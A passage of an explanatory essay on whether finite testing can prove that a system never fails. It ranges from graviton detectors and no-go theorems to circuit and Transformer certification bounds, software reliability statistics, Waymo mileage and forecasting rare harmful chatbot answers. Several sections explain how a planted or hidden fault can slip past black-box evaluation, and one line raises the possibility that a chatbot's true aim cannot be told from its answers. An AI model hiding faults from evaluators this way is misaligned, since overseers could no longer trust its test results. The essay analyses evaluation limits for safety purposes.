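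The bar would also use a different source, the waves that LIGO already detects from colliding neutron stars and black holes, rather than hot stars. About 10³⁶ gravitons in such a wave interact with the detector, which needs to absorb only one. Tobar and colleagues calculate that a strong wave would make an 1,800-kilogram aluminium bar jump about once a second. LIGO would record the same wave, so the experimenters could remove most of the background without a shield by ignoring anything that happened at other times.

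For a collision of neutron stars like the one LIGO detected in 2017, a 15-kilogram beryllium bar would be enough, under these assumptions:

- The experimenters can cool the chosen vibration to its lowest energy and keep its surroundings at about a thousandth of a degree above absolute zero.
- The bar has a quality factor of 10¹⁰. At 100 vibrations a second, it would take about six months to lose most of its energy.
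- A sensor can monitor the vibration continuously and pick out a single jump.
- Energy is conserved in each jump, not only on average.

Even then, the chance that the wave adds exactly one phonon is at most 37%. The design allows up to about a 30% chance that heat alone adds a phonon during a 40-second observation. A single click that coincided with a collision would therefore be weak evidence, and the experimenters would need many such coincidences.

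Dyson's proof does not cover the bar, because the bar measures energy instead of distance. The bar also takes one graviton from a strong wave, whereas Dyson asked about a wave that consists of a single graviton.

### What a click would prove

Carney (2024), the proposal's main critic, accepts in *Comments on graviton detection* that such a detector could work, but objects that clicks would not be "proof or even evidence" that gravity is quantised, meaning that gravitational waves are made of gravitons. If gravitational waves were smooth, as in Einstein's theory, and only the bar obeyed quantum mechanics, the bar's own energy levels would still make it absorb energy in steps, and it would click at the same average rate. Click rates therefore cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, just as answers that either of two aims would produce cannot show which aim a chatbot has.

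More refined data could distinguish the smooth-wave explanation from the quantum one. If physicists repeat a run many times and count the clicks in each, a smooth wave always produces counts whose variance is at least as large as their mean. Some quantum states produce a smaller variance, which physicists observed with light in the 1980s. For gravity, the departure from the smooth-wave prediction shrinks with the square of the detector's efficiency, the fraction of the wave's energy that it absorbs. Carney puts that fraction at about 10⁻³³ for CAST, an instrument built to look for particles from the Sun, so the effect would be far too small to measure. The test would also need an exotic source of gravitational waves. These obstacles are practical, since no theorem forbids the test.

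Supporters of the bar reply that the smooth-wave explanation violates conservation of energy, because the bar gains a phonon while the wave loses nothing. Carney answers that nobody measures the wave afterwards, so the experiment could not reveal the violation. *Stimulated absorption of single gravitons* (2024), by some of the bar's proposers, concedes that single jumps "do not conclusively prove" that the radiation is a quantum field. *Probing Quantum Structure in Gravitational Radiation* (2025) argues that clicks would still significantly strengthen the theoretical case. Carney's mathematics isn't in dispute. A physicist who is confident that energy is conserved in every jump can count a click as evidence for gravitons, but the experiment can't provide that confidence.

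The old prediction might hold even if an experiment succeeds. Rothman and Boughn agreed to count a click as a detection only if the detector held less than one graviton at a time, because a smooth wave would then carry too little energy to explain the click. The waves that LIGO detects contain about 10³⁸ gravitons in a cube one wavelength across, so by that standard a click in a bar detector would not count as detecting a graviton.

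### Where the search stands in 2026

Nobody has yet detected a graviton by anyone's standard. Pikovski, who co-proposed the bar, wrote in August 2026 that existing devices are too small and cannot yet resolve such low-energy phonons. He is building a prototype, and told Nautilus in *We Will Find a Graviton Before We Find Dark Matter* (2026) that a working detector might be ready "within a decade or two". *Sound waves come in quantum jumps* (Demming, 2026) reports the first observation of fundamental quantisation in mechanical vibrations, the effect the bar relies on.

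Germain Tobar, the first author of the bar proposal, has become less hopeful about it. In *Tests of the quantisation of gravity with gravitational wave detectors* (November 2026), Tobar called the required quality factors "incredibly severe" and recommended looking again at LIGO-type instruments. The idea builds on *Wave-particle duality in the measurement of gravitational radiation* (Loughlin, Tobar and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the choice of measurement determines whether radiation looks like waves or particles. A passing gravitational wave shifts the frequency of some of the light inside the instrument. Physicists would separate out the shifted photons and count them, instead of using the light to measure distance.

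Tobar estimates a signal of a million photons a second and noise of six photons a second, but calls this a quick initial analysis. The estimate assumes a filter about a hundred times better than the best available. If the scheme works, it will avoid Dyson's limit by changing what physicists measure, while using the same kind of instrument that the limit concerns.

Sen and Vedral (2026), in *'Seeing' the quantum ripples of spacetime*, propose another design, an electrically charged bar in a cavity full of photons, where adding photons makes a graviton-induced jump more likely. They say this completely circumvents Dyson's argument, though so far the design is only a calculation.

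### How each kind of argument fails

Dyson's proof and the Jupiter-sized detector went wrong in different ways, although both calculations remain correct. Like the Weinberg–Witten theorem, the proof stops applying when someone drops a premise. Most of its premises appear in the calculation, such as the two mirrors and the measurement of distance, so a physicist can check each one for a way around the proof.

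Rothman and Boughn's numbers are still right for hydrogen atoms and hot stars. Their argument was weak because nobody could prove that its list of detectors and sources was complete. Their paper already contained the formula for a heavier target, but for eighteen years nobody could tell from it that the conclusion was in danger. The missing pieces were a way to count single phonons in a heavy object and the idea of using a strong wave. A practical argument can also fail without any new idea when more resources become available, such as a larger computer. But a new design may only replace one set of extreme requirements with another, and the bar's quality factor could turn out to be an example.

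The strength of a practical impossibility claim therefore depends on how complete its list of methods is, and the claim should say when that list was made. This applies to AI testing and to the argument that nobody can run life-critical software long enough to show that it is sufficiently reliable. A proof about black-box testing is more like Dyson's, because it can be final for that method and still leave open what an evaluator could learn by examining the model's weights.

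### The same result in two contexts

A sound theorem may not answer the question someone brings to it. In *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, Cuffaro (2015) distinguishes a theoretical context, where physicists ask what nature could be like, from a practical one, where they ask what machines people could build. A mathematical result becomes a no-go theorem only when it is combined with one of these questions, because which explanations are plausible depends on the question.

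Cuffaro's main example concerns three particles in a quantum state named GHZ after Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger. Detectors far apart each measure one particle's spin along direction x or y and get +1 or −1. Whenever one detector measures x and the other two measure y, the three results multiply to +1. This gives three equations, one for each choice of the detector that measures x. If each particle carried fixed answers from the start, multiplying the equations together would use every y answer twice, so the y answers would cancel and the three x answers would have to multiply to +1. Quantum mechanics predicts −1 every time, and experiments agree. In the theoretical context this is a striking refutation of fixed answers, since in principle a single run is enough.

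It doesn't apply in the practical context. Three ordinary computers can imitate all these results if one sends another a single bit indicating which direction it measured, so that the second can reverse its answer when necessary. Secret messages between particles would seem like a conspiracy as an account of nature, but such messages are easy to build into a machine.

Cuffaro imagines a man called Ray, who has a black box that he says is a quantum computer. Ray won't open it, but he offers to run a calculation that depends on a GHZ state. A sceptic who can describe an ordinary machine that would give the same output with only a few extra resources is right to remain unconvinced. To convince the sceptic, Ray could open the box or run other measurements on the GHZ state, which an ordinary machine could probably imitate only with unlimited communication. Evaluators of AI systems are usually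 in the sceptic's position, because people built these systems for a purpose, which may have included good test results.

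## Can a finite set of tests show that a system never fails?

Cuffaro's sceptic doubts Ray because an ordinary machine could produce the same output as a quantum computer. An evaluator can raise a similar doubt about any list of passed tests. As in the addition example, whenever a system f passes, some other system g gives the same answers on the tested inputs and wrong ones elsewhere. Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help, because g would have given the same answers and the evaluator would have chosen the same tests.

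This argument works for any number of tests, as long as at least one input is untested and g is a system that the evaluator might really be facing. Wu and colleagues give the argument for a "completely unrestricted model", which could be any function from inputs to outputs, but every real system has a limited size. The obvious way to build g is to store a table of all the tested inputs, which would take up terabytes after a trillion tests. An evaluator who knew that the system's file was only a few gigabytes could rule out that version of g.

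But a faulty system doesn't need a table. A program that does what f does except on input z needs only the program for f and a check of whether the input equals z. Wu and colleagues prove that even a strict limit on size allows faults of this kind.

### A hidden interval of failures

The theorem, number 3.10 in their paper, concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates such as AND and OR. Each circuit takes n bits and outputs a single bit, where 1 stands for a failure on that input and 0 for a success. C(f) is the number of inputs, out of all 2ⁿ, on which the circuit f fails. The evaluator makes at most T queries, by any rule at all, and then has to estimate C(f) to within M. If

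T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2),

then no evaluator can do this with a probability of at least 2/3 for every circuit of up to s gates. The only condition on s is that it be at least some fixed multiple of n.

In the proof, a coin toss decides which circuit the evaluator gets. On heads, the circuit never fails. On tails, it fails on a randomly placed interval of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, where the inputs are numbered from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

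If an evaluator follows a fixed rule, the rule always leads to the same T queries as long as every answer is 0, so those queries can be treated as a list written in advance. Each query has a chance of about (2M + 1)/2ⁿ of landing in the interval. The chance that at least one does is at most about T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ, which the theorem's condition keeps to 1/4 or less. All T queries therefore miss the interval with probability at least 3/4.

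In those cases the evaluator sees only zeros from either circuit and must give the same estimate for both. The true counts are 0 and 2M + 1, and no number lies within M of both. The estimate is therefore wrong for at least one of the two equally likely circuits, so the overall chance of error is at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which exceeds the allowed 1/3. Choosing queries at random doesn't help, because a random strategy is a random choice among fixed rules, each of which fails at least 3/8 of the time on average.

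A small circuit can have such an interval of failures, because it only needs to check that the input is at least a and at most a + 2M, where a is the start of the interval. Each comparison takes a number of gates proportional to n, so a few hundred gates are plenty for 64-bit inputs. A few thousand bits can describe such a circuit completely, yet trillions of answers may not reveal which circuit it is, because nearly all of them are zeros that the evaluator would have seen anyway.

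### How much the hidden failures matter

With 64-bit inputs and M equal to one million, the condition allows T to be as large as 2⁶² divided by 2,000,001, or about 2.3 trillion. An evaluator who sends a million queries a second for nearly four weeks therefore cannot reliably tell a circuit with no failures from one with two million. The claim that a circuit never fails corresponds to M = 0, where the evaluator must tell a perfect circuit from one with a single bad input. Even 2⁶² queries, which would take about 146,000 years at the same speed, are not enough to do that reliably.

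Two million failures among 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs is about one in 10¹³. If the inputs in actual use were spread evenly, a service that handled a billion requests a day would fail roughly once in 25 years. Failures this rare matter mainly if someone seeks them out. An attacker who can only send queries would need trillions of attempts, just as the evaluator would. The danger comes from people who know more about the system, such as a programmer who planted the fault or someone who has stolen the code.

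A failure that affects only a small share of possible inputs can also be common in practice if those inputs come up often. If the 64-bit input is a time in seconds and the system fails on two million consecutive inputs, it would fail on every request for about 23 days.

### Testing everything, or knowing the structure

Theorem 3.10 only sets a lower bound on the number of tests, since querying all 2ⁿ inputs would show whether the circuit ever fails. For 20-bit inputs, that is about a million queries, which a laptop could run in seconds.

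This method can't be used on chatbots. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a list of perhaps 100,000. That allows about 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of only twenty tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that has led to a thousand safe answers may lead to a harmful one next time. No finite number of repetitions can show that the probability of a harmful answer is exactly zero. This theorem-like limit would remain even if the chatbot accepted only one prompt.

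The alternative to testing every input is to know something that connects the tested inputs to the rest. For instance, random tests easily expose a wrong parity function because it disagrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs. The two functions count the ones in different sets of positions, so some position, say position 3, is in only one of the sets. The inputs form pairs that differ only at position 3. Changing that bit changes one function's answer but not the other's, so the functions agree on exactly one input in each pair.

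An evaluator can also avoid the small risk that random tests carry by using inputs that each contain a single 1. Each answer shows whether the position of that 1 belongs to the set. With 64-bit inputs, 64 such tests determine the function on all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs with certainty.

Parity functions are easy to certify because a parity function cannot be wrong on only a few inputs. They also have small circuits, but that isn't what makes them easy to certify. A circuit with a hidden interval is about as small, and its failures can all fall within that interval. To certify that a system never fails, an evaluator who doesn't try every input needs some reason to believe that any failures would also occur on inputs in the test suite.

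Programmers sometimes supply that reason with a proof. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes how they divide the inputs into classes, prove that if a program is right for one member of a class it is right for all of them, and then test one member of each class.

AI researchers have begun to propose structural assumptions of their own. *Certifiable Evaluation* starts from a table of many models' scores on many tasks, and assumes that a few underlying abilities, plus random noise, account for all the scores. If r abilities are enough, then results on a well-chosen set of tasks can support guarantees about tasks that nobody has run, while a benchmark with fewer than r tasks supports no useful guarantees. These guarantees only cover scores, and a model could get exactly the predicted score on a task and still fail on some of its prompts, so the assumption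 does not help show that a system never fails.

### Machines with memory

Exhaustive testing is impossible for a system whose answers depend on everything that came before, because there are infinitely many possible histories. A finite test suite can still sometimes be complete. The classic case is the finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state and the next input determine its output and its next state.

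In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore proved that, for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, a different machine would have given the same results. One way to build it is to copy the original machine, add a counter, and change the behaviour once the count passes the length of the experiment. The counter needs more states for a longer experiment, so the theorem depends on having no limit on the number of states.

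Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, added such a limit. No algorithm can choose reliable tests for every program (the problem is undecidable), so Chow considered only programs whose control structure is a finite-state machine. The tester has a full description of one machine, with n states, and wants to know whether an unknown machine behaves identically. The unknown machine is assumed to accept the same inputs, have at most m states, and start every test from the same state. Chow treated the known machine as a design that might contain errors and the unknown one as the correct version, but the theorem applies equally to checking a black box against a specification.

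Each test begins with inputs that take the known machine into one of its states and through one transition. It then applies up to m − n further inputs to explore any extra states, and the full set of tests covers every possible sequence of these inputs. Each test ends with inputs that tell the known machine's states apart. Chow proved that if the two machines respond alike to all these tests, they respond alike to input sequences of any length.

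A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, coin and push. A coin always produces a click and leaves the turnstile unlocked. An unlocked turnstile opens when pushed and then locks again, while a locked one blocks the push, so one push tells the two states apart. If the unknown turnstile also has at most two states, Chow's method gives the first three tests in this table, leaving out shorter tests contained in longer ones.

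| Test | Correct turnstile | Turnstile that credits a second coin |
|---|---|---|
| push, push | blocked, blocked | blocked, blocked |
| coin, coin, push | click, click, opens | click, click, opens |
| coin, push, push | click, opens, blocked | click, opens, blocked |
| coin, coin, push, push | click, click, opens, blocked | click, click, opens, opens |

A two-state machine that passes all three tests can behave in only one way. A push at the start is blocked, while a push after a coin opens the gate, so the machine must be in different states before those two pushes. These are its only two states, and the last push in each test shows which one it has reached. The three tests, with eight inputs in total, therefore certify the turnstile for every possible sequence of coins and pushes.

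The turnstile in the right-hand column has a third state, which stands for two paid passages. It passes all three tests, but it lets someone through twice after two coins. If the tester allows for three states, Chow's method gives six tests, including the one in the last row of the table. Each additional state doubles the number of tests. Allowing for ten extra states requires 3,072 tests, and allowing for thirty requires about 3.2 billion. The number grows faster for machines with more kinds of input, because each extra state multiplies it by roughly k for a machine with k inputs.

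A cleverer method could not avoid this growth. Yannakakis (2006) illustrates this with a machine that works like a combination lock. It can behave correctly until it receives one particular sequence of inputs, and each extra state makes that sequence one step longer. A tester who doesn't know the sequence has to try every possible sequence of that length.

Chow tried the method with pencil and paper on three real designs. A process-control module with five states and four inputs needed 48 tests, which revealed a subtle error that common branch-coverage methods could miss. Part of a telephone switching system needed 135 tests, and a graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400. In all three cases, Chow assumed that the correct version had no more states than the design. Allowing for two extra states in the graphics language would have raised the number of tests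 to about 130,000. The limit on states comes from human judgment, so the certificate is only as reliable as that judgment.

A language model running on a computer with finite memory is also, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine, so Chow's theorem applies to it. But the model's response can depend on the whole conversation so far, so it may have as many states as there are possible conversations. That number is so large that the theorem is useless for testing language models.

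### Dijkstra's remark

Three tests can show that a two-state turnstile has no bugs. Edsger Dijkstra's often-quoted remark that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence" is therefore false as a universal statement. The argument leading up to it in his *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) is more careful.

Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of them, but all of them had to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones a program would need. Dijkstra concluded that nobody could convincingly show the multiplier was correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope was to take its structure into account. He gave his famous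 remark, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, as a corollary of this argument.

For that multiplier, the obstacle was a lack of resources. A thousand modern processors, each checking a billion products a second, could test all 2⁵⁴ in about five hours. But a 64-bit multiplier has 2¹²⁸ possible multiplications, and checking them all at a billion billion a second would take about ten trillion years.

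Dijkstra's remark therefore holds for a black box when it has too many inputs to try and the tester knows nothing else about it. Even where a complete suite exists, it can only show that a program meets its specification, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, and the specification may be wrong. A turnstile's specification fits in four lines, but nobody has written a comparably exact one for "never gives a harmful answer".

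### Is there a similar bound for neural networks?

Wu and colleagues prove their theorem only for circuits and say that they "expect" something similar for neural networks. The closest result so far comes from Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. They assume that someone who knows the right function picks the most revealing examples, which makes the tester's job easier. They ask how many examples it takes to rule out every other function that a network of a given size could compute.

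Their sharpest result concerns networks of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set level. Suppose such a network can compute a function with s gates in at least two layers. If the network being tested might have s + 1 gates, only a set of examples that includes all 2ⁿ inputs can show that it computes the function correctly. The extra gate can detect one particular input and make the output wrong there, without changing the output for any other input. There is one such faulty network for each of the 2ⁿ inputs, so each example rules out only one.

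They prove the same for Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Here the extra parts are one attention head (a component that gathers information from different positions in the text) and six more numbers in the network's internal representation of each position. Without these parts, some functions need only a modest number of examples, which grows as a power of n. An error this small about the network's size can therefore determine whether a practical test suite is possible.

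If the claim allows a number of failing inputs that grows only as a power of n, the number of examples needed still grows exponentially with n. That number becomes manageable if the claim allows failures on a fixed share of all inputs, but with 64-bit inputs, a share of one in a million is about 18 trillion failures.

Commercial language models do not fit the theorem exactly. The Transformers in the proof give a single yes-or-no answer, and their attention heads attend only to the highest-scoring positions, whereas real heads attend to many positions to varying degrees. These differences seem unlikely to prevent a hidden exception. A more serious doubt is that ordinary training might almost never produce the faulty networks in the proof, although someone could build them on purpose. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier.

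In a relevant experiment, the researchers trained small Transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct, with 150 models for each of three number lengths. Each model had to pass large training and validation checks without a mistake before they tested it on pairs of numbers they had held back. One model made errors with 8-bit numbers, ten did with 10-bit numbers, and 44 did with 12-bit numbers.

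The ten faulty 10-bit models made a median of five errors each on a test set of about 3.1 million questions, and no two of them failed on the same question. Ten well-chosen questions would have exposed all ten models, but only someone who already knew where the errors were could have chosen them. An evaluator picking questions at random would need 3,010,601 of them, or about 96% of the test set, to have a 95% chance of catching all ten models. Concentrating on the kinds of question where errors were most common helped, but one of the faulty 12-bit models made no errors on those questions.

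Most of the models made no errors on the held-back pairs, so training favours correct solutions, at least for short numbers. But in the others, ordinary training produced isolated failures much like those in the proofs, without anyone planting them. These networks were far smaller and simpler than a commercial chatbot.

A finite set of tests can show that a system never fails if it covers every input, or if the evaluator knows enough about the system to be sure that any failure would show up in the tests. Neither condition holds for today's language models. This would change if a theorem showed that training always produces networks whose failures spread widely, as a parity function's do. However, the addition experiment is already a counterexample for small Transformers.

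## How many tests does it take to show that failures are rare?

An evaluator who can't show that a system never fails can still put a ceiling on how often it fails. Suppose the system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and the evaluator runs n independent tests on inputs from the same mix. The chance that every test comes out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

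(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n tests with no failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Showing that a chatbot fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about 3 million tests without a failure. Even then, a service with a billion uses a day could fail up to 1,000 times a day. Showing that it fails at most once a day would take 3 billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of the service's traffic.

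Without further assumptions, no analysis of the same failure-free run could lower the 3/n ceiling by much, because a system that fails once in n uses still often passes n tests, as in the example of the 10,000 safety prompts. A system has a good chance of passing only if its failure rate is far below the claimed limit. A system that fails exactly once in a million uses has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million tests without a failure. For a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about one in 28 million. A single failure during the test raises the ceiling from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

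These figures depend on four assumptions, as do the calculations for aircraft and cars below:

- The tests are independent. If 3 million prompts are really 3,000 templates with 1,000 rewordings each, and the system treats all rewordings of a template alike, the evaluator has in effect run 3,000 tests. The ceiling is then one in a thousand.
- The system stays the same. An update can introduce new failures, so strictly speaking the count starts again after each one.
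- The test inputs come from the same mix as the inputs in use.
- The judge recognises every failure. If an automatic judge misses a fifth of them at random, the ceiling rises to 3.75/n. People may judge better, but at a minute per answer, 3 million answers would take one person about 25 working years.

### Software that may fail once in a billion hours

Aviation engineers ask for much lower failure rates. The most quoted requirement, for civil airliners, is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The official requirement excluded software faults, but they thought it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers put numbers on the other risks.

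The rule of three works for hours as well as for separate tests. Showing a rate below one failure in 10⁹ hours takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for one copy of the software. Running copies in parallel shortens this to 34 years with 10,000 copies, or about four months with a million. The copies must be identical, and each must receive its own inputs, because copies that replay the same flight count as only one.

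Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement ten times stricter, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. If 10,000 copies ran at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. They added that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

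Testers can also save time by running software faster than in real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs only about 16 days of testing to reach the same standard. But a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so it has no idle time to skip.

A chatbot is much easier to copy. If each test takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies can finish 3 million tests in a little over eight hours.

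### Why debugging and redundancy do not help enough

When testers find a failure, they usually fix its cause, and the software then tends to run longer before it fails again. Reliability-growth models extend this trend to predict how reliable the repaired program is. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs in an earlier experiment. In one of them, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, meeting the ten-hour requirement would take a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it. Across the six programs, finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

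Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first and leaves those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence that it hadn't except another long run without failures. A developer who retrains a chatbot after each harmful answer has the same problem.

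Engineers protect hardware against breakdowns by installing several components and using the majority output. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write three versions of a program. Suppose each version fails on one execution in a million. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on about three executions in a trillion. At one execution a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

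John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. One reason is that programmers can make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

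Measuring how often the versions fail together runs into the same problem, because joint failures can be too rare to appear in tests. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times more often than independence predicts. A century of testing would still have a better than 90% chance of showing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can refute the independence assumption for unreliable software but can never confirm it for ultra-reliable software.

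The same objection applies to a filter that checks a chatbot's answers. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts and the filter misses one harmful answer in 100, multiplying the two rates gives one harmful answer getting through per million prompts. That is correct only if the filter also misses one in 100 of the harmful answers that this chatbot gives.

These arguments don't amount to a no-go theorem. Butler and Finelli thought it unlikely, but still possible, that someone would find a formula for calculating the reliability of a redundant system from quantities that testers can measure in a reasonable time.

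### Starting from an earlier belief

An evaluator usually knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian statistics combines such prior beliefs with test results. Littlewood and Strigini describe a belief about the failure rate with two numbers, a and b, and show that after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running for another t hours without one is

R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

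When a = 1, for example, R(t) falls to one half at t = b + t₀. Before any testing, the evaluator gives even odds that the system will run for b hours without failing, and each failure-free hour of testing extends that period by one hour. An evaluator with no prior belief has b = 0, so 1,000 failure-free hours justify only even odds that the system will run for another 1,000. To reach even odds of a million hours after the same test, the evaluator must have given even odds of 999,000 hours before it began.

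Conservative Bayesian methods ask for less. The evaluator states one belief, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything that the belief leaves open. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a chatbot fails at most once in 10 million uses, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails less than once in a million. The worst case puts the 90% on a rate of exactly one in 10 million and the remaining 10% just above one in a million. After n clean tests, the probability that the rate is below one in a million is then at least

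0.9e^(−n/10,000,000) / (0.9e^(−n/10,000,000) + 0.1e^(−n/1,000,000)).

This reaches 95% after about 830,000 clean tests, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. But if the evaluator starts out only 50% sure, it takes about 3.3 million, so the prior belief doesn't reduce the number of tests needed.

The 90% is hard to justify. A developer might point to past successes. Littlewood and Strigini use the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) for the chance that the next product will succeed after n successes in n attempts, if the evaluator began with no opinion. Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is above 90%. But a success here means that an earlier chatbot failed at most once in 10 million uses, and confirming this by testing would have taken about 30 million tests without a failure for each chatbot. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini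 knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

They concluded that, with the methods available in 1993, combining several kinds of evidence raised the reliability that engineers could demonstrate, but not to ultra-high levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 still recognised in 2010 that such levels are very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

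Another approach is to design the whole system so that its safety doesn't depend on ultra-reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear plants that forbid engineers to assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further safety the plant needs.

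### Three hundred million driverless miles

Driverless cars are a large-scale case of this problem. Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety* (2016), uses the 2013 death rate on American roads as its benchmark, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

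More informative claims need far more driving. The relative uncertainty in a count of x rare events shrinks roughly as 1/√x, so estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If driverless cars' true death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, a study needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough test miles before release to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths.

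Ten years later, Alphabet's Waymo has driven about as far as the smallest of these targets. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. In October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Waymo's autonomous mileage had passed 300 million, according to the Chinese news report *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026).

This does not establish Kalra and Paddock's claim, because 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. An empty driverless Waymo was involved in a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, according to Humanoid Liability, a website on liability for robots. The benchmark counts all deaths, regardless of who is to blame. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

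The miles don't fit the other assumptions well either. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, whereas the benchmark covers all American roads. Waymo also recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, so the total combines miles from different versions.

The evidence about injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. That means roughly three crashes instead of about 58, a difference far too large to be luck. The comparison excludes freeways and adjusts for where in each city the cars drive, and Waymo concedes that no comparison is perfect. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the American insurance institute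 IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes.

Kalra and Paddock had expected injury rates to be easier to measure than death rates, since injuries are about 70 times as common. A large improvement also takes less driving to detect than a small one. But anyone who concludes from the injury figures that the cars cause fewer deaths is assuming that the two rates fall together. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reports, the fleet would need about 40 more years to reach the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure the death rate directly, or about four years if it were ten times as large.

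Most of the evidence also came after release, from cars carrying paying passengers on public roads. Waymo's mileage therefore does not refute Kalra and Paddock's argument, which concerned what a developer could show before release. They recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in, because some uncertainty would remain at release.

### Forecasting failures that the tests did not find

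Investigators can use injury crashes to learn something about deaths before there are enough deaths to count. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to chatbots. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once, so an ordinary test that sends the request once would probably record a pass. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each query gets a harmful answer, then use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be.

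The forecast needs an assumption about the tail, meaning the small share of queries with the highest probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the tail takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into the score −ln(−ln p) and assume that the scores have the shape called Gumbel. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In effect, they assume that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor.

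The following invented numbers show how this works. The factor here is two thirds.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Chance of a harmful answer to it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 0.5% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.6 | 3% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 9% | Forecast |

An evaluator who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no harmful answer. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that produces a harmful answer about 3% of the time.

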